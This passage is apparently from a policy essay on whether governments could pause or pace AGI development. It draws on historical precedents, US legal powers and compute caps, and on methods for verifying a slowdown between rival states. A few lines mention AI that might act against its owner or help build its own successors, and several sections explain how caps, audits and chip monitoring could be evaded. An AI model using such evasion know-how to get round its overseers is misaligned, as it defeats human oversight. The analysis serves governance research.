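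The inspectors could compare the enrichment plant's operating history with what the government declared, because a plant can produce only a limited amount of uranium. AI inspectors may not have a similar check, because a copy of a model's weights takes up very little space, and examining the computers that trained the model would not reveal how many copies exist.

### The pause on virus experiments

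Gain-of-function research changes a virus or another biological agent to give it new or stronger abilities, for example to see whether bird flu could evolve to spread between people. In October 2014, after a series of safety failures at federal laboratories, the Obama administration stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals.

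Most of the affected work took place in universities with funding from government agencies. The U.S. government (2014) said it had stopped the experiments it funded by contract, while scientists with grants were under a "voluntary pause". It only encouraged researchers with other funding to join the pause. The head of a funding agency could exempt work urgently necessary for public health or national security.

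Officials used that power often. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) first identified 18 projects that might have to stop. Its director, Francis Collins, later said that 21 were affected and 10 of those had received exceptions, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*, which left 11 fully covered. When the pause ended, Collins played down the change because the NIH had kept funding some of these experiments throughout (Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*).

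The government expected its review to take 12 months. The pause lasted 38, because it could end only once officials had adopted a new policy for funding this research. An advisory board commissioned a 1,000-page study of the risks and benefits and finished its recommendations in June 2016. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and the pause ended on December 19 that year, as the NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) explains. When a pause has no fixed end date and research can resume only after a new decision, slow bureaucracy prolongs it. An AGI pause under the same rule might also outlast its planned length, though far more people would be pressing for a quick decision.

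Some scientists were ready to resume at once. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, whose team had helped start the controversy by making a bird flu virus that spread between ferrets, said he would propose experiments he had been unable to do during the pause (CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*). Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, would have liked to see the new review system work before the pause ended.

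The Trump administration has since gone much further by banning federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research on any biological agent (*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). The NIH called this the first explicit prohibition (*Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). Scientists must halt work that may have violated the ban and report it within 24 hours, and those who don't can lose federal funding for up to five years. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the ban will make it harder to respond to outbreaks (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

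According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research in the United States, including privately funded work, would require a new statute. The executive branch stopped the work it funded on its own authority, but it needs Congress to stop the rest. This is good evidence for the claim, made by supporters of state control, that a government can stop its own programmes more easily than private ones. It is weaker evidence that a government would use the same power over AGI, because the research consisted of a few dozen academic projects with almost no customers or investors.

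### The pause that biologists called themselves

In July 1974, 11 American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that the experiments might create bacteria that resisted antibiotics or carried tumour viruses. No government had ordered the halt, and nobody could enforce it.

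Researchers apparently complied. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk. For the riskier experiments, they proposed using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The NIH turned their recommendations into formal guidelines in June 1976.

The pause lasted about seven months, and scientists gave up little by observing it because they could work on something else in the meantime. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and many of the scientists knew one another. Many also depended on the NIH for money, so they had reason to expect trouble if they ignored the letter. The commercial stakes were only beginning to appear. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, and Genentech, the first major company to use it, started in 1976.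 In 2012, virologists also voluntarily stopped certain work on bird flu for about a year (Akst, in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*).

The AI employees' appeal of July 2026 was similar to Berg's letter and had far more signatures. But Berg and his co-signatories ran their own laboratories and could stop their experiments the same day, whereas most of the AI researchers work for companies whose managers decide what to train.

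The 1974 moratorium also affected only scientists who worked openly. At about the same time, the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, partly to make weapons with the new genetic methods. The Western biologists who had agreed on precautions knew nothing about the programme.

### What went with stopping

Four conditions appear repeatedly in the programmes that stopped. The leaders thought the work had little military value, the head of government made the decision personally, an acceptable substitute was available, or the threat that had justified the programme had gone.

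| Programme | Low military value | Head of government's decision | Substitute | Threat gone | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | No | Continue | None | Germany yes, Japan no | Continued |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | No | Stop | Existing weapons and laboratory work | No | Stopped for 34 months |
| US biological weapons | Yes, beside nuclear weapons | Stop | Nuclear weapons | No | Ended |
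| Soviet biological weapons | No | Continue in secret | Nuclear weapons | No | Continued for about 20 years |
| South African bombs | Yes, by 1989 | Stop | Trade and diplomatic acceptance | Yes | Ended |
| US virus experiments | Yes | White House paused funding | Safer experiments | Not applicable | Paused for 38 months, with exceptions |

Soviet leaders kept their biological weapons even though they had nuclear ones, so having a substitute was not enough to make a government stop. Losing the original enemy was not enough either, since the United States kept building atomic bombs after Germany and Japan had surrendered. Low military value looks like the most important factor. Both weapons programmes that ended for good had little military value, while nuclear tests, which had more, resumed within three years.

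Nixon and De Klerk each decided in their first year in office to end programmes that earlier leaders had started. A new leader can close a predecessor's project without admitting a mistake. New leaders do not always do so, since Truman was new in 1945 and continued the atomic bomb programme. Still, the Nixon and De Klerk cases suggest that the president who founds a national AGI project may be less likely to stop it than the next one.

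State control also makes stopping easy once a leader wants to stop. Nixon acted only about ten months after his inauguration, and De Klerk approved the plan within about two months of taking office. Neither had to win a lawsuit, compensate shareholders or persuade competing companies.

### Which conditions AGI meets

Governments see military value in AGI. President Trump sees AI as a contest to be won, and China's leaders have given no sign that they think it matters less. Their view could change if they came to believe that they could not control the most advanced systems, as the Qiushi essay warned. Biological weapons were unattractive partly because they could harm the side that used them, and an AI that might act against its owner has the same drawback. Convincing evidence of that danger might do more to slow development than a change of ownership would.

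The heads of government who matter most have not decided to stop AGI development. A public project would help a later president who wanted to stop it, but it would not help while Trump opposes a slowdown.

AGI comes closest to meeting the condition that an acceptable substitute exists. A government or company could keep using current models, which are already useful, or build specialised systems for medicine and weather forecasting, without trying to build AGI. But this would satisfy a country only if it did not expect a rival to get something much better. Nixon could give up biological weapons because a nuclear arsenal would deter others from using them, and nobody knows whether today's weapons and models would deter a country that had AGI.

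The United States and China also still see each other as threats, and neither expects the other to collapse as the Soviet Union did. A mutual pause might reduce the threat for a while, much as the test moratorium did. The historical cases make a temporary pause of a year or more plausible if both leaders wanted one. They give much less reason to expect either country to renounce AGI permanently while it still sees AGI as the way to win.

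### How far the comparison goes

Six government programmes are a small sample, and they differ in almost every respect. The four conditions also come from programmes whose outcomes were already known, so their fit is unsurprising. A fair test would require writing down the conditions first and then applying them to a larger set of programmes, including little-known ones.

Secrecy can make governments look more restrained than they are. In 1978, a historian would probably have counted the Soviet Union among the countries that had given up biological weapons, although its programme was continuing in secret. A programme that now appears to have ended may also still be running.

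Governments can also stop a programme without the public ever learning of it. If De Klerk's government had kept its secret, as it first hoped, one of the two lasting halts to a weapons programme would be missing from the list. Sweden spent about two decades preparing to build a nuclear weapon before giving up in the 1960s, and few people have heard of that effort. Suppose governments seriously considered 40 dangerous programmes and quietly dropped 20 of them early on. If historians know about all 20 that went ahead but only four of those that were dropped, they will conclude that governments stopped 17 percent of the time rather than 50 percent. This possible undercount weakens claims that governments "seldom" stop.

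The comparison provides even less evidence about whether private companies would do better. Companies did not build nuclear or biological weapons for themselves, so there are no private programmes to compare with the public ones.

Money is probably the biggest difference between these weapons programmes and AI. South Africa's nuclear programme and America's anthrax programme earned nothing, and stopping them saved money. AI companies already earn billions of dollars, and a government that owned them would give up much of that by stopping.

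The supersonic airliner is a closer commercial parallel to AGI. The US government was paying most of the cost of a Boeing aircraft meant to compete with the Anglo-French Concorde and a Soviet rival. In March 1971 Congress ended the funding because of the cost, the noise and possible damage to the atmosphere, although both foreign projects continued. Boeing could not afford to continue alone, so the project ended. Withdrawing public money would not stop AGI in the same way, because private investors are eager to pay for it. A government that closed its own AGI project would also have to forbid companies to restart it.

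## How a government would impose a halt or a compute cap

A government can tell its own staff to stop, but it needs a law that lets it stop a private company. American officials have found such laws at short notice, though those laws deal more with who may use a technology than with how fast anyone may develop it.

### Stopping a state project

A president could halt a state project by ordering the official in charge to stop, and the order could take effect the same day. The next president could reverse it just as easily. In June 1977 President Carter cancelled production of the B-1 bomber but let test flights continue. President Reagan revived the aircraft in October 1981, and the air force eventually bought 100. A paused AGI project that kept its researchers and data centres could restart much faster than a bomber programme.

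Congress may want the project to continue. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who wants to cancel funding that Congress has approved must ask for its consent and release the money if Congress does not agree within 45 days of session. But in 2025 the Trump administration withheld about $4 billion of foreign aid until the money was about to expire, and the Supreme Court let it keep withholding the money while a lawsuit continued.

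Congress can also end a project by refusing to fund it. This usually takes until the next budget, but it is harder to undo. In October 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, after the government had spent about $2 billion and dug roughly 14 miles of tunnel. The staff found other jobs, and nobody finished the collider.

If contractors do the work, the government can end most of their contracts at any time. It pays them for the work already done, but not for the profit they expected from the rest. A contractor with other investors could then continue at its own expense, unless a law prevented it.

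### Stopping private companies

Congress could forbid large training runs or require a licence for them. Passing such a law would probably take months or years, and the president could veto it.

Once a licensing law exists, an agency can act almost as quickly as a president who commands a state project. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded Boeing's 737 Max on March 13, 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people, and kept it grounded for 20 months while Boeing fixed it. Although the agency had the power to act quickly, China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before it did.

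Without a new law, a president would have to rely on powers Congress has already granted. The Defense Production Act might let the president direct chips away from large training runs. After declaring an emergency, the president can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. That could cut off foreign investors or customers, but the act would be hard to apply to an American company that trains a model in Texas with American money. Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a technology is sent abroad or shared with a foreigner in the United States.

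| Lever | How soon it could work | How it could end |
|---|---|---|
| Order to a state project | Same day | A new order |
| Cutting a state project's budget | Usually the next budget | New funding, if the staff and equipment still exist |
| Ending contracts | Days | New contracts |
| New statute | Months or years | Repeal, a court ruling or an expiry date |
| Refusing a licence | Same day, once a licensing law exists | The agency approves the work, or a court overrules it |
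| Export control | Same day | The department withdraws it |
| Emergency powers | Days | The president, Congress or a court ends it |

### The steel seizure and compensation

The best-known limit on such improvised powers comes from the Korean War. On April 8, 1952, a few hours before steelworkers were due to strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. He said the army could not do without steel. The companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, that he had no power to seize the mills. No statute authorised the seizure, and Congress had considered giving presidents that power in 1947 but decided against it.

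Justice Jackson's separate opinion is the usual guide to presidential power. A president's authority is strongest with the permission of Congress and weakest against its wishes. When Congress has said nothing, the outcome depends on the circumstances. A president who halted all frontier training by decree would probably fall into this middle category today, and into the weakest one if Congress had just voted down a pause.

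The steel seizure case is just as much of a problem for people who want state control. A president could not take over Anthropic and OpenAI, and then slow their work quickly as a state project, unless Congress authorised the takeover or the companies agreed to it. If Congress were willing to pass a law that large, it could put the same effort into passing a halt instead.

Even an unlawful order can work for a while, as when Truman's government held the steel mills for 55 days. But judges can suspend such an order within days, so it is an unreliable basis for a long pause.

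The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Two decisions about mines suggest that a halt would be much cheaper than a takeover. In 1943 the government took control of coal mines to end a strike, and the Supreme Court later held that it had to cover some of the losses that one owner, Pewee Coal, incurred during that time. In October 1942 the government ordered most gold mines to close so that the miners would dig metals the war effort needed instead. The mines stayed shut until the middle of 1945. In 1958 the Court held that the government owed their owners nothing, because it had not taken possession of the mines or put them to its own use.

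Buying two AI companies worth a trillion dollars each would cost about $2 trillion, more than a quarter of what the federal government spends in a year. The government might owe them no compensation if it only barred them from training larger models, especially if they could still use their chips to serve customers. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking of property, which would have required compensation. A permanent ban on training would carry a greater risk of having to pay, as would an order to hand over model weights, since the Court has recognised trade secrets as property.

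### Anthropic in June 2026, and Didi in 2021

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic by sending it an "is-informed" letter. The department uses these letters to notify a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export, and it can send one without the public notice that a new regulation requires. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic then needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models.

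Anthropic could not separate American users from foreign ones, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. It called the order a "misunderstanding" and said the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied it to the whole industry, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. On June 26 the government allowed a few vetted users to access Mythos 5. On June 30 it lifted the controls, and Anthropic began restoring access. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that the company chose to cooperate rather than go to court.

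The episode lasted 18 days. It shows that the US government can stop a private developer from selling a model on the day it decides to, without owning the company or asking Congress. It also shows how much depends on the company's response. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export law unprecedented, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* asks whether a company exports anything when a foreigner types a question and a model answers. No court has ruled on the issue, because Anthropic did not sue. It might have struggled to win, since Congress has exempted most export control decisions from ordinary judicial review.

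The letter did not forbid training, so Anthropic's American researchers could have kept building the next model while the public had no access to the current one. If the department extended such a letter to unreleased models, foreign researchers would need licences to work on them, which might slow a laboratory considerably. But this would be a strange way to slow AI, because the effect would depend on how many foreigners each company employed, and a company that hired only Americans could ignore the requirement.

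China's government has restricted a private technology company for much longer. On July 2, 2021, two days after the ride-hailing company Didi began selling shares in New York, the internet regulator announced a cybersecurity review and told Didi to stop registering new users. On July 4 it ordered app stores to remove Didi's app, though people who already had the app could still book rides. Didi paid a fine of about $1.2 billion in July 2022 and could not accept new users again until January 2023, a year and a half after the review began.

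Both governments acted within days, and neither company challenged its order in court. The Chinese government kept its order in place longer, perhaps because Didi's customers and investors had less influence over it than Anthropic's had over the US government. But both orders limited access to a product, and neither government has publicly used such an order to stop a company from training a frontier model.

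### State laws and bills in Congress

No American state caps compute either, and the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois don't limit how fast a company can train its models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

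California came closer to a halt in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model promptly. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. A state compute cap would leave a gap because a developer in San Francisco can train its models in another state.

In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. Developers would then need approval to deploy their most advanced systems. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison and that several employees of AI companies support the bill.

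The ban would cover more than its title suggests. The sponsors' summary defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is roughly what most people mean by AGI. Companies would argue about whether their existing models already qualified. The temporary pause has no fixed end, so an administration could prolong it by leaving the agency unfinished or end it by quickly approving weak rules.

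Cappelletti wrote in September that the bill faced long odds in a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won both houses and take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) says this makes strong AI legislation much more likely, but Trump would still have to sign it, unless two-thirds of each house voted to override his veto.

Sanders has also tried to slow AI by restricting data centre construction. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced in March, would ban new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. The House version would also stop existing ones from expanding, according to the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). In March, the Associated Press' *Ocasio-Cortez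 and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber. A building ban is easy to enforce because the construction sites are too large to hide. But developers could keep training AI in their existing data centres, so the ban would slow AI only a little at first and more each year.

### Amodei's speed limits

Amodei's proposals became much stronger during 2026. In June, he defended Anthropic's plan to let the government block or reverse releases in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing frontier models to aircraft. Independent testers would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that made the other three worse. In November, he proposed letting the government also block training and internal use when the risk to the public was unacceptable, under a defined procedure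 to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports giving the government the power to order a halt, though he expects bitter disputes about which risks are unacceptable because nobody yet knows how to measure them well. He works for the AI Futures Project, which wants AI research to pause as soon as possible.

Amodei's speed limit on recursive self-improvement would apply even to models that nobody had shown to be dangerous. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait. The Straits Times points out that Anthropic's own 14-day wait is far shorter than the one Amodei recommends for everybody.

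The wait would delay AI less than one might expect. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate and assumes for the sake of argument that Anthropic needs six more generations of models. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, but the delay would be shorter because work with the previous model would continue.

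Lifland's figures are similar. He expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and to delay AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's model, so the two estimates are not independent. Lifland assumes the rule covers every small improvement. If it covered only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, a company could release a series of slightly better models and argue that none of them qualified.

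According to the same model, Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next AI model will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research continued in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic used the delay to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, The Straits Times reports.

All of these delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. His fifth principle, pacing the frontier as a whole, would have to supply most of that time, and there is little agreement about how to do it. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means". He expects governments to try it soon anyway, and to choose a bad method if nobody has worked out a better one.

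### How a compute cap works

A compute cap is the most concrete method on offer because it sets a numerical limit on the arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications, that a training run can perform. An auditor estimates a run's total by multiplying the number of chips by the top speed of each chip, the share of that speed the run uses, and the run's length in seconds.

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 30 days. Each can perform 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip from 2022, and the run uses 40 percent of that. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, so the total is

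10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10^6 ≈ 10^25 operations.

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, which is now a small amount for a frontier developer. A large training cluster can hold 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, each with a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second. At 40 percent of that peak, the cluster performs about 10^20 operations a second. It would reach 10^25 in 28 hours and 10^26, the level at which President Biden's order required a report, in under 12 days. After 90 days it would have performed about 7.8 × 10^26 operations, still within a cap of 10^27.

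An auditor can also check the total against the size of the model and its training data. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for every token (a word or piece of a word) the model learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, again about 10^25. If the chip records gave a total ten times as high, the developer would have to explain what else the chips had been used for.

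The law also has to define which operations count toward the limit. Otherwise, a company that hit the limit could stop, call the result a finished model and start a second run to improve it. California's SB 53 deals with this by counting the compute for later fine-tuning toward its threshold for regulating a model. The European Commission's guidelines also count the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Because chips perform low-precision operations faster, the law has to set how many of them equal one high-precision operation.

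Developers would report their totals, and the government could check them independently. A cluster of 100,000 Blackwell chips draws around 200 megawatts, about as much as 160,000 American homes, so the electricity company knows about it. The very few firms that sell such chips know who bought them. A law could require sellers to register large orders and data centre owners to find out what their biggest customers were training. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a similar rule for foreign customers of American cloud companies. If a developer broke the cap, the government could order the data centre's owner to cut off the developer's access.

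### Why a fixed cap loosens

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer can do nine times as much effective training under the same compute cap after two years.

A threefold annual improvement in algorithmic efficiency is close to the best-known measurement. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, so it fell by a factor of 2.8 in one year and 8 in two. The uncertainty is large, since a halving time of 14 months would make the two-year factor only 3.3, and a halving time of five months would make it 28.

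Those figures come from a time when people did nearly all the research. In November the evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. If algorithmic progress alone sped up that much, the compute needed to reach a given capability would halve every four months, and a fixed cap would permit 64 times as much effective training after two years.

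Even a fixed cap would slow development at first, because companies could no longer add chips to each run. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used in the largest training runs had been growing four to five times a year. Combined with better algorithms, this growth multiplies effective training compute by about 13 a year. If runs were capped at the size of today's largest, only the algorithms would improve, and the factor would fall to 2.8. If capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, progress would continue at about two-fifths of its former speed, or around four-fifths if AI sped up the improvement in algorithms.

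To hold effective training compute constant, the government would have to lower the cap as algorithms improved. At the rate that Ho and colleagues measured, a cap of 10^27 would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10^26 after two years. Each reduction would restrict smaller developers who had done nothing new, and they would have good reason to object. An agency could make these changes much faster than Congress, but only if the law let the agency set the cap.

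### What a training cap misses

Developers also use compute to run finished models, which can do much of what training does. A model often gives a better answer when it spends longer on a question. Models can also write training material for their successors or test ideas for better algorithms. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so the 10^25 operations in the earlier example would be enough for a model with 100 billion parameters to write 50 trillion tokens. That is about what 190,000 copies would write in a month at 100 tokens a second. The real number would be lower, since chips are usually less efficient at running models than at training them. But a cap on training runs would not restrict any of those copies, even if all of them were doing AI research.

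Several recent proposals would restrict AI research as a whole. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to making AI more capable. In their example, a company without a limit uses 64 percent of its compute for such research and 19 percent for serving customers. They estimate that a limit of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They do not think a year is enough, and want governments to use it to arrange something more lasting.

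A limit on the share of compute a company uses for research also permits more research compute as the company buys more chips. Lowering the share from 64 percent to 15 percent cuts research compute by about three-quarters. But if the company's total compute triples every year, its researchers will have as much as before after about 16 months, though still far less than they would have had without the limit.

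*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests reserving 70 percent of compute for customers, 25 percent for safety research and 5 percent for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, to prevent them from passing off ordinary research as safety work. For a complete pause, the government could require companies to use all their compute to serve customers. Lifland and colleagues think the United States could require a slowdown today with almost no preparation. That may be true of the technical side, but the president would still need a legal power that nobody has yet tested.

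Companies would also argue about what counts as capabilities research. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI. They note that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but this would leave no compute for safety research.

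A waiting period avoids some of these arguments, since it only requires companies to do their research with older models. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly prefer limits on research compute but would ideally use both, because the limit slows research immediately and the wait has more effect later. Both methods require someone to monitor how chips are used. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could break almost any such rule on unmonitored computers.

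Under Larsen and Dean's scheme, each company would log every job on its chips and sort the jobs into categories. An outside auditor would check the totals before the company published them, perhaps every two weeks. Dean and Larsen (2026) admit in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that the basic version would not stop a determined cheat, but they think auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent with additional measures. If they mean 6 percent of all compute, a company that reported using the permitted 15 percent for research might really be using 21 percent. Exceeding the limit by 40 percent in this way would weaken the slowdown but not undo it.

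### Private data centres or a classified programme

A government could impose a cap on its own project more easily than on private companies, but the cap would be harder to keep, at least if the project was classified.

Private developers leave records with other companies. Anthropic, for example, rents much of its compute from Amazon and Google, whose invoices show how much it uses. A cloud company earns money from every training run and might prefer not to ask questions, but ignoring a violation would risk its whole business for one customer. Rivals and employees could also expose cheating. Outside records are weaker for Google, Meta and xAI, which train models in their own data centres, so a regulator would depend more on auditors, chip sales and electricity use.

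In a classified programme, the cap might be secret. Auditors would need security clearances, and they would report to the same government that wanted the programme's results. The president who set the limit could quickly raise it, and perhaps only a few members of Congress would find out. A civilian state project could avoid many of these problems by publishing records of its compute use.

The US government has broken its own rules at secret weapons plants before. For years the Department of Energy said that the federal law on hazardous waste did not apply to its nuclear weapons plants, until a court disagreed in 1984. Five years later, FBI and environmental agents raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver where the contractor Rockwell made plutonium parts for bombs. Rockwell pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid $18.5 million. One part of a government can therefore enforce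 the law against another, even at a secret weapons plant. But the agents at Rocky Flats were enforcing a public law passed by Congress. If a president capped a classified AGI project by a private order and later ignored it, investigators would have no law to enforce.

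## Whether rival states could verify a slowdown

The FBI could search Rocky Flats because American law applied there. Neither American nor Chinese agencies could search data centres in the other country. If the two countries agreed to slow down, each would know only what the other let it see and what its own spies found out.

### What there is to check

Inspectors need different information for different kinds of slowdown. To check a cap on training runs, they have to know where the chips are and whether anyone is using them for a large run. To check the waiting period that Amodei proposes, they have to know which model a company's researchers are using. A ban on research that makes AI more capable would be the hardest to check, because a researcher can have a good idea without using a data centre.

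Chips are the easiest part of a slowdown to verify. Scher and colleagues note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. China is building its own supply chain, but a new one is hard to hide.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveyed inspection methods and found that most of the technical ones needed years of further work, but that countries could often make up for this by giving inspectors more access.

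| Method | What it can detect | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and sales records | Missing or undeclared chips | Could start now | Chips sold before tracking began |
| Inspectors and cameras | Chips moved in or out of a known site | Could start now | Needs the host's permission |
| Satellites and power use | Large secret sites | In use | Misses small sites |
| Records of computing jobs | Forbidden training at a known site | Partly ready | Needs very accurate records |
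| Slow connections between chips | Makes large training runs impractical | Needs minor changes to equipment | Does not stop finished models doing research |
| Security devices on chips | A chip's location or type of work | Roughly one to five years away | A state might break them |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and research | Could start now | Depends on people taking risks |

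### Finding the chips

As a first step, each country could declare its AI chips, and foreign inspectors could check them against the list and install cameras to make sure nobody moved them. This works only if the list is nearly complete. A country that hid 2 percent of a million chips would have 20,000 to use in secret.

Chips could also report their own location. Several servers in known places would each send a chip a message and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. The chip would sign its replies with a secret key. Scher and Thiergart consider theft of this key the main danger, because another device near the servers could then answer in the chip's place.

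Satellites can find large data centres without the host's permission, but a group of 1,000 H100 chips would draw only about 1.5 megawatts, which a large factory's power use could easily disguise. The table below shows which sites Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find, and how long each site would need for two sizes of training run. The times assume that each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second.

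| H100 chips at a secret site | Could a rival find it? | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Almost certainly | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | Difficult below this size | 4 months | 317 years |

A country could hide enough chips to break a cap of 10^24 operations, but it would struggle to hide enough for a training run a thousand times larger. As algorithms improved, it would need to hide fewer chips to train an equally capable model. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after three years 10,000 hidden chips could do in six weeks what would take them more than three years now. Many small sites might also work together on one model, so Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret buildings.

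### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know whether anyone is training a forbidden model on them. The operator could keep a record of every job, and inspectors could rerun a sample to check whether the results match. The operator would also have to show that the recorded jobs left too little chip time for a forbidden run.

The lower the cap, the more accurate these records have to be. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips needs less than three hours to perform 10^24 operations. To rule out a single run of that size over 90 days, its operator would have to account for about 99.87 percent of the chips' time. With a 6 percent margin of error, which Larsen and Dean hope for in their domestic scheme, the unexplained time would allow more than 40 forbidden runs. But if the cap were 10^27 operations, the same data centre could not exceed it within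 90 days even if all its chips worked on one run.

Rerunning a job also means showing someone the code and data. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing this in a data centre that both countries trust not to leak, which they call "a tall order".

Slowing the connections between chips would reveal much less. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas chips that answer customers' questions send out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting groups of 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with everything else. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code. However, one group of 128 H100 chips could still perform 10^24 operations in about 90 days, so this method works better for a looser cap.

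A more thorough solution is to attach to each chip a secure processor that would compare the chip's memory with the job its owner declared. A protective case could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on such devices and thought the best designs were still two to five years away.

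None of these methods would easily detect AI research done by already trained models, because from the outside it looks much like ordinary use. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to superintelligence in this way. By September 2026, Amodei was warning that AI was helping to build its own successors. An agreement signed now would therefore have to cover what existing models are used for as well as the training of new ones. One approach is to keep a model inside a single well-guarded data centre and monitor everything it does, but this would be hard to reconcile with its customers' privacy.

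### Watching the researchers

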